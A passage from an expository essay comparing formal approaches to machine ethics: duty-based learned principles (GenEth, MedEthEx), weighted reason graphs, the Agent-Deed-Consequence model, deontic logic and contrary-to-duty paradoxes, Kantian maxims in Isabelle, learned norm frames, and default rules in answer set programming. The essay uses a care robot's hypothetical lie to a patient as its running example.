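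GenEth begins with the most general principle, whose lower bounds of (−2, −2, −2) are low enough for both examples to meet. It then raises the bounds until the negative example no longer meets them. Here it only has to raise the bound for autonomy to −1.

In the next case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Now the car should take control, and the difference is (0, 2, −2). No single set of bounds can cover both positive examples and exclude both negative ones, so GenEth adds a second set. The principle becomes:

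```
Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
or  Δlane ≥ 1
```

A case in which the driver is speeding to a hospital introduces two more features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people, but the principle already gives the right answer. In the fourth case, a bale of hay is ahead, and a car close behind will hit the driver's car if the driver brakes suddenly. The driver starts to brake. The ethicist judges that the car should take over, but the existing principle would have left the driver in control. GenEth therefore tightens the set that gave the wrong answer by adding a bound on imminent harm, and it adds a new set for preventing collisions.

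After six cases, the principle has five sets of bounds:

```
Δlane ≥ 1
or  Δcollision ≥ 1
or  Δharm ≥ 1
or  Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1
or  Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1
```

The names refer to duties, so a positive Δharm means that the act does more to prevent harm.

This principle fits all six cases but can contradict itself on a new one. Suppose a car can avoid hitting a parked lorry only by leaving its lane. Swerving is preferable to staying under the second line, because it is better at preventing a collision, but staying is preferable to swerving under the first, because it is better for keeping in lane. None of the six cases set these two duties against each other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases do not cover every interaction and expect more cases to refine the principle. But they also want a car to use the principle to rank its possible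 acts from best to worst, which is impossible when each of two acts is preferable to the other.

GenEth checks the cases for contradictions. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. A scale is widened only to resolve such a conflict. For example, an ethicist might think that the robot should accept Mr Smith's refusal to take an afternoon walk but should press him about his heart tablets. If both cases have the same values for benefit and autonomy, the program detects the conflict, and the ethicist can widen the benefit scale by giving the tablets a value of +2.

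Another advantage of the method is that the program can explain its choices. It can identify the line of the principle that settled a choice and the cases from which it learned that line.

### Asking five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the system's. All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

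This result is weaker than it looks because about 60 per cent of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles, and one of the five ethicists, who agreed with the system every time, was the project's own. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. Two of them disagreed on three questions each, one on four and one on seven. With two options per dilemma, random answers would match about half the time. The test is fair evidence that other ethicists share most of the judgements that went into the program, but much less evidence about new cases.

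The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson point out that people are also least likely to let a machine decide in this area, because it is so ethically sensitive.

### Where the integers come from

In all these programs a person supplies the integers, and much of the moral judgement goes into choosing them. The verdict for the cancer patient depends on whether his refusal is fully autonomous, and it changes from trying again to accepting his refusal if the doctor records +2 instead of +1. MedEthEx asks the user a series of questions, designed with ethicists' knowledge, and converts the answers into integers. This makes different users more consistent, but a person still has to decide when a fear is irrational.

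A related objection is that nobody can say whether one unit of harm equals one unit of disrespect. Jeremy adds these units together, which is valid only if they are comparable. The lower bounds in MedEthEx and GenEth don't require this, because they compare the harm in one act with the harm in the other, and the judged cases determine how much harm is worth how much autonomy. The format still treats the steps on each scale as equal, since moving from −1 to +1 counts the same as moving from 0 to +2.

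A designer might prefer to give each duty a weight and add up the results. Anderson and Anderson report that they had proved this inadequate, and the four training cases in MedEthEx are enough to show why. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The better act must have the higher total, so:

- The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b.
- The virus case requires a > b.
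- The cancer case requires n + b > a.
- The surgery case requires 2b > a.

The virus and surgery cases together give 2b > b, so *b* is positive, and *a* is larger than *b*. But the antibiotic and cancer cases give 3a > 4(n + b) > 4a, which is impossible if *a* is positive, so no set of weights fits all four cases.

But this proof depends on the integers used. A fully autonomous refusal overrides any amount of harm, yet the scale puts it only one step above a refusal that is not fully autonomous. If the designer recorded a fully autonomous refusal as +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.55 and 1 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The impossibility therefore comes partly from the scale, not only from morality. Lower bounds are still safer, because they do not require the designer to guess the right scale in advance.

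Anderson and Anderson also address the worry that a list can hold only a fixed set of features, replying that GenEth's list grows and shrinks with the cases. In response to the worry that the list omits time and probability, they call these "meta-features", which affect a feature's value at a given moment and which another part of the system would calculate. They also defend inductive logic programming against statistical methods such as support vector machines, arguing that these can handle complicated relationships but explain almost nothing, and are less suited to a field where agreed examples are scarce.

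These evaluations also rely heavily on consensus. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* presents the method as a version of John Rawls's approach to ethics, in which a philosopher generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases, and repeats the process. The starting intuitions in MedEthEx came from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist. Critics can reply that experts may share a mistake, and that agreement among five people proves nothing. Anderson and Anderson argue more modestly that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. When ethicists disagree, GenEth can show whether they differ over features, degrees or priorities.

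That policy is reasonable for a medication reminder but harder to apply when doing nothing is also a choice. If ethicists disagree about the lie to Mr Smith, the robot must still either tell it or not. Particularists would object to the format itself, because it permanently fixes whether each feature counts for or against an act.

### Reasons with weights

A newer model, presented in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024), drops this restriction. It represents a case as a graph of normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an act. Each reason has a default weight. Amplifiers and attenuators can change that weight, as in Guarini's account, but here they have numerical values. An undercutter, like Guarini's disabling conditions, reduces the weight to zero.

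In one example, you can either eat a piece of cake or give it to your niece. You promised your mother you would eat it (weight 2), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy earlier, which is a reason against rewarding her (3). Her regret over the theft is an attenuator of weight 2, and your mother's release of you from the promise is an undercutter.

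| Option | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the cake | 0 + 2 | 2 |
| Give it to your niece | 3 + 2 − (3 − 2) | 4 |

Giving her the cake has the highest total, so it is the only permissible option and therefore required. If your mother had not released you, the totals would be 4 and 4, and you could do either.

This format can represent the jump in weight that the MedEthEx cases needed, since "the refusal is fully autonomous" could be an amplifier of the reason to accept it. It can also represent Mr Smith's hypothetical request that the robot use any trick it likes to get him out of his chair. In an illustrative encoding, his health is a reason for lying with weight 2, and the deception is a reason against it with weight 3. Lying totals −1 against 0 for honesty, so it is forbidden. His request undercuts the reason against deception, which raises the total for lying to 2. The lie then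 becomes required rather than just permissible, because the model makes the best option obligatory whenever there is no tie. Most people would think that Mr Smith's permission leaves the robot free to be honest.

Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights from judged cases with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It works in these steps:

1. Create ten candidate solutions, each a list with one weight for every consideration, and set all the weights to 2.5.
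2. Score each candidate by the number of training cases in which its weights give the correct permissible acts.
3. Keep the candidates with high scores and replace some of the others with mixtures of two parents.
4. Change one randomly chosen weight to a random value between 0 and 5.
5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 100 generations.

They tested the algorithm on artificial data. A computer generated a large weighted graph, used parts of it to produce 500 cases with five options each, and then deleted the weights. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and predicted the verdicts in the other 300. With 50 considerations in the graph, it got about 90 per cent of the new cases right, and with 100 it stayed well above 80 per cent. Random errors in up to 40 per cent of the training verdicts barely reduced its accuracy.

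That last result is suspiciously good, and Alcaraz and colleagues investigated it. When they skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight, they still got the right answer in 62 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the formula for combining weights. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the structure of the graph, which records which facts are reasons, for which acts, and what modifies them. A human expert would have to supply that structure in a real application. The experiments also used the same kind of model to create the verdicts and to predict them, so they show that the algorithm can recover weights of this kind but not that human moral judgements have them. Alcaraz and colleagues say that the framework is not yet ready for real-world use.

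They compare their model with GenEth, which is "flat" because every consideration is of the same type. GenEth usually has only five degrees for each feature, while their weights can be as fine as the designer likes. Someone must also remove contradictions from the data before GenEth can learn from it. However, GenEth produces a principle that people can read, while the weighted model produces only numbers.

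### Agent, deed and consequences

Psychologists and philosophers have tried to measure such weights in people. The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model divides a moral judgement into evaluations of the agent's character and intentions, the act, and the consequences. Each evaluation is positive or negative, and the three correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. The model includes formulas for mixed cases. For example, the overall judgement can still be positive if the agent and consequences are good but the deed is bad. Mr Smith's case fits this pattern, since a well-meaning robot tells a lie with a good result.

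Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, tested the model with two stories. In the low-stakes story, a man steps on a bloody needle, and his doctor suspects syphilis. In the high-stakes story, an armed jewel thief hijacks a small plane, and one of the passengers is a martial arts instructor. Each of the model's three parts has a good and a bad version, which makes eight versions of each story.

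| Part | Syphilis story | Plane story |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The man has been loyal to his wife, or has cheated on her | The instructor wants to protect innocent people, or to keep the jewels |
| Deed | He tells her what the doctor suspects, or lies | He calms the thief, or cripples him |
| Consequences | He is healthy, or he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms | Everyone else on board is saved, or they die |

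The first experiment used only the syphilis story. Dubljević and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of 525 people. Each person read all eight versions and, after each one, rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was, from 1 to 10. In the second experiment, 786 people each read one randomly chosen version of each story, so they could not compare versions. The next table shows how many points the rating rose when a part changed from bad to good.

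| Part | Syphilis, first experiment | Syphilis, second experiment | Plane, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Consequences | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

All nine effects were statistically significant. The deed mattered most when the stakes were low, and the consequences mattered most when lives were at risk. The participants' sex, age, education and social status made no significant difference.

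According to the coefficients from the second experiment, the combination of good agent, bad deed and good consequences averaged about 4.3 in the syphilis story and 8.3 in the plane story. This is a problem for any program that stores only three plus or minus signs, because the formula that predicts a positive judgement fits one story and not the other. A designer would need different weights for different kinds of situation, and would have to decide which kind applies to Mr Smith's household.

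The parts also affected each other. In the syphilis story with a bad outcome, telling the truth raised the rating by 2.8 points for an unfaithful husband but by 6.2 points for a loyal one. A simple sum leaves out such interactions, but they added little overall. Including all of them in the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 47 to 51 per cent for the syphilis story and from 34 to 35 per cent for the plane.

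The comparison of high and low stakes rests on one story of each kind, and the deeds in them also differ. Crippling an armed hijacker is much easier to defend than lying to one's wife about a disease, so the deed's smaller effect on ratings in the plane story may have little to do with the stakes. The experiment also varied every part of the stories independently, so the outcome does not depend on the deed, and the wife may fall ill whether or not her husband tells her the truth. The ratings therefore measure how people react to news of a good or bad outcome, which is not quite the same as how they weigh the consequences of an act.

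Later studies have found other patterns. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* (2023) reports that when the deed was bad, neither the agent nor the consequences appeared to affect the judgement. In that setting, a bad deed worked more like a veto than a weight. Representing a veto requires something other than a simple sum, such as a set of lower bounds.

Researchers have also begun to adapt the model for machines. In *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (2025), Cecchini and Dubljević develop it for automated driving, where they want a framework that can combine several ethical considerations and check whether they are consistent. Shipman (2025) reports on a version for smart cities by Daniel Shussett and Dubljević. Shussett says the next step is to simulate many scenarios and technologies to see whether the model behaves consistently and predictably.

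*Goodness behind a wheel*, a 2026 study of traffic scenes, suggests that predictability will be hard to achieve. It presented some scenes as text and others as audiovisual simulations. Overall, a good agent raised the ratings by 2.39 points and good consequences raised them by 1.05, while the deed had no significant effect. But people rated the good deed 1.66 points higher than the bad one in the simulations and 1.37 points lower in the text. Consequences had the largest effect in the text, at 1.97 points, and almost none in the simulations, where the agent's character had an effect of 3.72 points. A designer who took the weights for an automated car from written stories would therefore give too little weight to the driver's character and might get the sign of the deed's effect wrong.

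## Rules that attach a verdict to a kind of act

As a data structure, a norm has a condition, a kind of act and a deontic status. In "if a person is in your care, do not lie to them", the condition is that the person is in your care, the kind of act is lying, and the status is forbidden. To apply a norm, a program only has to recognise the kind of act and check the condition, whereas with duty lists and weighted reasons it has to calculate a verdict for each case.

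### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic deals with statuses such as "obligatory". It needs only one basic operator, O, where O*A* means that *A* is obligatory. We can define the other statuses using O, "not" (¬) and "and" (∧). *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) explains each status in terms of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Only some of these worlds are morally acceptable.

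| Status of *A* | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O*A* | *A* is true in every acceptable world |
| Forbidden | O¬*A* | *A* is true in no acceptable world |
| Permitted | ¬O¬*A* | *A* is true in at least one acceptable world |
| Omissible | ¬O*A* | *A* is false in at least one acceptable world |
| Optional | ¬O*A* ∧ ¬O¬*A* | *A* is true in some acceptable worlds and false in others |

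Everything obligatory is also permitted, as long as there is at least one acceptable world. This use of "permitted" differs slightly from ordinary speech, where "you may eat here" usually means that eating is optional.

Obligation behaves much like necessity, which philosophers define as truth in all possible worlds. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* points out that whatever is necessary is true, whereas people often fail to do what is obligatory. A logic for norms must therefore handle cases where an agent has already broken a norm.

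### What a robot should do after it has lied

Suppose the care robot has told Mr Smith the story about the junkyard. The following four sentences all seem true, and they seem compatible. (The example is an illustration.)

1. The robot ought not to lie.
2. It ought to be that if the robot does not lie, it does not issue a correction. (Correcting a true statement would mislead him.)
3. If the robot lies, it ought to issue a correction.
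4. The robot lies.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, an obligation that applies only when somebody has violated another one. Apologies, fines and compensation all depend on such obligations. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that they cause trouble for the simplest deontic logics, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through the problem with a broken promise. With L for "the robot lies" and C for "the robot issues a correction", the same derivation runs as follows in standard deontic logic:

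```
1. O¬L
2. O(¬L → ¬C)
3. L → OC
4. L
5. O¬C            from 1 and 2
6. OC             from 3 and 4
```

Line 5 follows because the robot tells no lie in any acceptable world, and in every acceptable world where it tells no lie, it issues no correction. Line 6 follows because the robot has lied. The robot must therefore both issue a correction and not issue one. Standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts with the axiom ¬(O*A* ∧ O¬*A*), so the four sentences contradict each other. Dropping the axiom doesn't solve the problem, because in the usual systems a single conflict of this kind makes everything obligatory.

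Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much either. A designer could replace line 3 with O(L → C), but this follows from line 1 alone, because no acceptable world contains a lie. For the same reason, line 1 also implies O(L → the robot steals his slippers). Replacing line 2 with ¬L → O¬C removes the contradiction, but the new line follows from line 4, since an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. It also leaves the strange result O(¬L ∧ C), which means that the robot ought to tell no lie and correct it.

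Dyadic deontic logic avoids the contradiction by giving the operator two places. O(C | L) means that a correction is obligatory in the context of a lie. To see how this works, rank the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. The robot does not lie and issues no correction.
2. The robot lies and corrects the lie.
3. The robot lies and leaves it uncorrected.

The context excludes some outcomes, and whatever is true in the best remaining outcome is obligatory. If nothing is excluded, the robot ought not to lie. Once it has lied, outcomes without the lie are excluded, and the best remaining one includes a correction. So O(¬L), O(¬C | ¬L), O(C | L) and L can all be true together. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) likewise shows that Chisholm's own sentences are consistent when conditional obligation has two places. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) instead stores norms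 as constraints that a program can set aside.

A robot also has to know which obligation to act on now. José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who developed one of the best-known dyadic logics, derive both ideal and actual obligations from the same norms. The robot's ideal obligations are not to lie and not to issue a correction. Once the lie is a settled fact, its actual obligation is to issue one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Carmo and Jones treat an agent's decision as enough to settle a fact. A robot that has decided to lie but has not yet spoken would then have an actual obligation to correct the lie, though it could still tell the truth.

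*Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) shows a less obvious problem with the axioms of Carmo and Jones's most recent system. Suppose a student can get a grade from A to F. If only A and B are possible, the grade ought to be A, and if only C and D are possible, it ought to be C. In both cases it ought to be "A or C", and the axioms imply that this also holds when all four grades are possible. They also imply that an obligation remains when fewer grades are possible, as long as the student can still meet it. If an A becomes impossible, the grade still ought to be "A or C", so the student is obliged to get a C even though a B is available. Kjos-Hanssen checked this argument with the proof assistant Lean. A robot that reasoned this way could choose a worse option over its second-best one.

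### Maxims in a theorem prover

The test that Anscombe criticised comes from Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, under which a person must be able to will that everyone act on the same rule. Kant called such a rule a maxim, meaning the principle that an agent takes itself to be following. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) stores each maxim as a tuple of circumstances C, act A and goal G. For example, someone who is short of money (C) falsely promises to repay a loan (A) to get cash easily (G).

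| Term | Singh's definition |
|---|---|
| Willing a maxim | Whenever C holds, the agent does A |
| Effective maxim | G comes about if and only if the agent wills the maxim |
| Non-universalizable maxim | If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective |
| Formula of Universal Law | A well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is forbidden |

A maxim passes the test only if it would still achieve its goal with everyone acting on it. Singh takes this reading from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Its advantage over merely testing whether everyone could act on the maxim is clearest in the case of a mother who kills her crying children in order to sleep. Every mother could physically do this, but a mother who wills it also wills a world in which her own mother might have killed her, which defeats her goal.

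Singh wrote the definitions in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and finds some of them automatically. These definitions add about 100 lines to an existing version of Carmo and Jones's logic, with the Formula of Universal Law as a new axiom. A user states a maxim and some facts, and Isabelle tries to prove that the maxim is forbidden or permissible.

In the first worked example, a lie is a maxim whose act is knowingly stating a falsehood and whose goal requires somebody to believe it. Singh assumes that if everyone states the same falsehood, nobody believes it. The goal therefore fails when everyone lies, and Isabelle proves that lying is forbidden. A joke may also contain a falsehood, but its goal is to amuse, which doesn't require anybody to believe it, so Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

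The second example is an old objection to Kant. A murderer comes to your door looking for Sara, who is hiding inside, and you can protect her by lying. Korsgaard replies that the murderer must be concealing his purpose, so your maxim is to lie to a liar, and such lies can still work when everyone tells them. Singh uses Isabelle to prove that this maxim is permissible, but notes in a comment that the proof does not use the assumptions about belief, because they are too weak to yield a prohibition. The proof therefore doesn't test Korsgaard's explanation of why the lie would work.

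There is also a problem in the definition of a well-formed maxim. Singh wants to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", because the axiom would otherwise be inconsistent. The formula is:

∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A s)) w

An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second false. Taken literally, the formula therefore requires that in every possible world the circumstances hold, agent *s* does not do the act, and the goal does not come about. Then *s* never wills the maxim, so it is never true that everyone wills it. "If everyone wills it, it is not effective" becomes automatically true, and the axiom forbids every well-formed maxim, including maxims about joking. If "permissible" means "not forbidden", the proof about joking must start from contradictory premises, from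 which anything follows. The definition should probably require only that the circumstances can hold with neither the act nor the goal. Someone would then have to recheck whether the axiom is consistent and whether the examples still work.

Singh also ran eight tests of how a Kantian system should behave, such as never producing contradictory obligations. The new system passed all eight. An earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without any added axiom passed none. This is modest evidence for the new system, since Singh chose the tests and used them to guide its development.

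The care robot's maxim might be "When a patient refuses to exercise, say that I will end up in the junkyard, to get him to exercise." If every care robot told this story, no patient would believe it or exercise because of it, so the maxim would fail. The intended test therefore forbids this lie, which HERA's Kantian principle permits because the principle considers only whether the act treats Mr Smith as an end.

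### Action plans as reasons

Singh supplies the fact about trust as an assumption. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, would rather find out by observation whether it is true. They store a decision as an action plan, which states the agent's reasons and the act that the agent takes them to justify. For a shoplifter, the plan is:

(C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A₁(a)

Here C₁ means that agent *a* would like an item on display, C₂ that *a* can get away with stealing it, and A₁ that *a* will steal it. The arrow ⇒ₐ means that *a* regards the reasons as justifying the act, not that the act follows logically from them.

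Because reasons apply to everyone in the same position, the plan must pass a generalization test:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". The formula is true if *a* can rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s reasons still apply and *a* still acts on them. The shoplifter cannot rationally believe this, because if everybody stole whenever they could get away with it, shops would install better security and the thief would no longer get away with it.

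This test comes from ethics, and observation determines whether a plan passes it. Researchers could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. An ambulance driver might plan to use the siren on every trip because it saves time. If a study found that motorists would ignore sirens used this way, the plan would fail. Kim and colleagues want to avoid deriving what people ought to do from what they actually do, so they use opinions and behaviour only as evidence of whether a plan passes the test.

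A plan must pass two more tests. One requires it to produce at least as much total utility as any available alternative that passes the other tests. The result can depend on local custom. Pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where other drivers do not expect it, but may be acceptable where they do.

The plan must also respect other people's autonomy, which means it must not conflict with their ethical plans unless they have given informed consent. If you pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car she has not noticed, you use force but do not violate her autonomy, because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming. Her reasons for crossing and yours for pulling her back cannot both apply, so the two plans never conflict.

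This test works less well when the outcome is uncertain. In another example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver should brake, because the driver can rationally believe that braking will not cause a rear-end collision, even if one is likely, but cannot rationally believe that failing to brake is compatible with the pedestrian's plans. The verdict seems right, but the autonomy test would give the same verdict if a collision were almost certain and the second car were full of children, because it distinguishes only between possible and impossible outcomes.

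The format is also further from a working program than Singh's. Kim and colleagues borrow the notation of modal logic without defining a deductive system or a formal semantics, so a theorem prover has no rules to apply. They think that a program could generate the test propositions fairly easily, though less easily for utility, and that machine learning could help judge whether the propositions are true.

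In Mr Smith's case, an illustrative plan would list three reasons for the lie: he refuses to exercise, he believes what the robot tells him, and the junkyard story would get him to exercise. The plan fails if patients would stop believing robots that lied for these reasons. Researchers could survey patients to find out whether they would.

### Norms learned from conflicting statements

People usually learn norms by being told them. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that does the same, storing each norm in a frame with four slots. A frame for lying to patients might look like this:

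```
context:     a person in the robot's care
behaviour:   lying to that person
evaluation:  impermissible
prevalence:  rarely
```

The prevalence slot records how often people do something, and the evaluation slot records whether it is permissible. These can differ; for example, cheating is common, but few people think it is permissible. The system fills in the slots by parsing an English sentence. It maps "should" to obligatory, "may" or "can" to optional, and "should not" to impermissible.

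Different people may give the system different instructions. Olson and Forbus combine them with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of weighing evidence that can leave part of the weight uncommitted. Each statement gives a weight of 0.9 to one status and leaves 0.1 for "don't know". Suppose a bus driver says "You may eat on the bus" and a friend says "You should not eat on the bus". The system multiplies the weights:

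| | Friend: impermissible (0.9) | Friend: don't know (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver: optional (0.9)** | Conflict: 0.81 | Optional: 0.09 |
| **Driver: don't know (0.1)** | Impermissible: 0.09 | Don't know: 0.01 |

It then discards the conflict and divides the remaining weights by 0.19 so that they add up to 1. Optional and impermissible each get about 0.47, and "don't know" gets 0.05. For each status, the system computes a range from the weight that supports it to the weight that does not contradict it. It believes a status only if the middle of this range is at least 0.9. It believed that eating was optional after hearing the driver, when the range was 0.9 to 1, but after hearing the friend it no longer believed that eating was optional, nor did it believe that eating was impermissible. Olson and Forbus's full example adds three more sources, each a person or a sign, and the final weights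 are about 0.48 for optional, 0.48 for impermissible and 0.04 for obligatory.

This result is sensible when the evidence is divided, but the system gives a stranger's opinion the same 0.9 as the driver's, although the driver has more authority over the bus. The order of the statements also makes no difference, so old statements still count after the bus company changes its rule. Olson's later work has a separate method for conflicting statements from one speaker, in which more recent or more specific statements can override the others.

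Olson and Forbus tested the system on 235 sentences. It found a norm in all 100 sentences that contained one, and wrongly found one in 4 of the other 135, which included deliberately misleading sentences such as "Karli yelled in the library". After training, it answered all 94 questions about the norms correctly. These questions covered only norms it had just learned, so they tested reading and storage, not judgement on new cases.

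### Teaching the system that theft is a duty

A system that learns norms only from what people say will also learn any terrible norms they teach it. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) therefore adds five norms that no statement can override. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources. The fifth requires helping others.

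The system applies a prohibition to every more specific kind of act. For example, if someone asks about kicking a dog, the system creates an imaginary kick and infers from its stored knowledge that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one. Harming an agent is forbidden, so kicking a dog is too, no matter how many people have told the system that kicking dogs is good.

Olson and Forbus tested this in an "Inverted World", where every lesson is the reverse of the usual one. People there say you ought to hit others and eat with your fingers. The test used 34 moral norms and 75 conventions, taken from studies of moral development.

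| | With the five axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral norms judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Inverted conventions accepted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The system rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which it classed as a harm. It got all 27 cases based on a prohibition right, but only 1 of the 7 based on the duty to help. The difference comes from the rules of inference. "Do not harm" implies "do not kick", but "help others" does not imply "share your lunch", because there are other ways to help.

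The result for prohibitions is less impressive than it looks, because Olson and Forbus added missing concepts from their axioms to the knowledge base and, where the original studies disagreed on whether a norm was moral or conventional, chose the label that fitted the axioms. The test shows that the axioms can protect norms that fall under them, but not that five axioms cover morality. None of the five is specifically about lying. If Mr Smith's relatives all told the system that lying to him was fine, it would treat the lie as acceptable unless its knowledge base classed the lie as, say, a harm.

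The separate context slot avoids another well-known paradox. Helping a man who has been robbed implies that there was a robbery, so in a simple deontic logic, if you ought to help him, the robbery ought to have happened. A norm frame puts the robbery in the context slot and the help in the behaviour slot, so only the help is obligatory.

The slot also prevents the contradiction about the robot's lie, but the result is still somewhat strange. In Olson's 2025 theory, a norm applies as soon as its context is true, so once the robot lies, it must correct the lie, and the general norm against lying still applies. Since Olson defines an obligation as something true in every acceptable world, the robot again ought both to tell no lie and to correct the lie.

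### What each format can explain

Suppose Mr Smith's daughter asks why the robot may not tell him the junkyard story. The answers below are illustrative, and the last assumes that the knowledge base classifies the lie as a harm.

| Format | Possible explanation | How she could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Maxim | The story would stop working if every robot told it | Dispute an assumption in the proof |
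| Action plan | Patients would stop believing robots that lied for these reasons | Produce evidence that they would not |
| Learned norm frame | These people said that robots should not lie to patients | Find people who disagree |
| Norm frame with axioms | The lie is a kind of harm, and harm is forbidden | Dispute the link between lying and harm |

Isabelle can list every fact a proof uses, which makes Singh's explanations the most complete of the four. They may also be the hardest for the daughter to check, as the error in the definition of a well-formed maxim suggests. An action plan gives her a factual question she can understand, but somebody still has to answer it. A learned norm frame can only show who said what, which is a good explanation for a convention about eating on buses but a poor one for a ban on killing.

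### Maxims worded to pass the test

Critics of Kant have long complained that anyone can pass his universalizability test by describing an act narrowly enough. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." This maxim passes because so few people are called John Doe that their lies would not destroy trust. A care robot could pass the test in the same way with "When my patient is Mr Smith of 14 Elm Road, I will lie to get him to exercise."

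Singh concedes the point. Excluding names from maxims as morally irrelevant would require a definition of relevance, which the program lacks and Singh leaves to future work. A badly worded maxim can also fail when it should pass. For example, a man who wants to marry the man he loves might word his maxim as "When I am a man, I will marry a man". This seems to fail because humanity would die out if every man acted on it. Kantians reply that the real maxim is "When I love a man, I will marry him", which everyone could follow. In both cases, a human has to find the right wording before running Isabelle.

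Kim and colleagues give a better answer by requiring an action plan to contain the most general set of conditions that the agent takes as justifying the act. The shoplifter's plan refers to an item rather than a watch because the thief would have taken anything desirable. John Doe would presumably lie under any other name, so his name is not one of his reasons. With a robot, a designer could check this by changing the patient's name and seeing whether the robot still lies. But this answer depends on what the agent treats as a reason. If a designer had written a rule that applied only to Mr Smith, the narrow plan would accurately describe the robot and would pass the generalization test.

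In Olson and Forbus's 2023 system, prohibitions cover every more specific act and context, so describing an act more narrowly does not exempt it. If a designer added an axiom against lying, it would apply to John Doe, to the robot on Elm Road, and to someone who lies to a murderer to save Sara's life.

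## Context, preferences and exceptions

The case of the murderer looking for Sara is an exception to a rule most people would like to keep. A designer can write exceptions into the rule, but it is hard to think of them all in advance. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) give the example of a park that bans vehicles. Read literally, the ban keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs, which nobody wants to exclude, and lets in drones, which may be as disruptive as cars.

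### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

In classical logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion. If a program contains "every lie is forbidden" and "this is a lie", no further fact about the murderer will stop it from concluding that the lie is forbidden. In non-monotonic logic, a program can apply a general rule, called a default rule, as long as its facts don't establish an exception, and it withdraws the conclusion if a new fact establishes one. *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* describes it as commonplace to say that ethical rules are default rules.

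For the care robot, an illustrative version needs three lines:

```
forbidden(lie(X)) :- in_care(X), not exempt(X).
exempt(X)         :- asked_for_tricks(X).
in_care(smith).
```

The program concludes that lying to Mr Smith is forbidden. If he tells the robot to use any trick, someone adds `asked_for_tricks(smith)`, and the program no longer reaches that conclusion. An exception for emergencies would take one more line and leave the original rule unchanged. But if nobody has recorded that the visitor at the door is a murderer, the program treats him like anyone else.

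*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) uses answer set programming to compare three views of lying, including Kant's and Benjamin Constant's. Suppose you are hiding a friend from the Gestapo in occupied France, and they ask you where he is. Kant thought you should tell the truth even in such a case. His contemporary Constant thought there are many moral principles, some more general than others, and that you should apply the one that best fits the situation.

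Ganascia's Aristotelian program chooses an act that is not unjust, which depends on how bad its worst consequence is compared with those of other acts. The program contains two default rules about values, given here in simplified form:

```
worse(murder, A) :- not better(murder, A).
worse(lie, A)    :- not better(lie, A).
```

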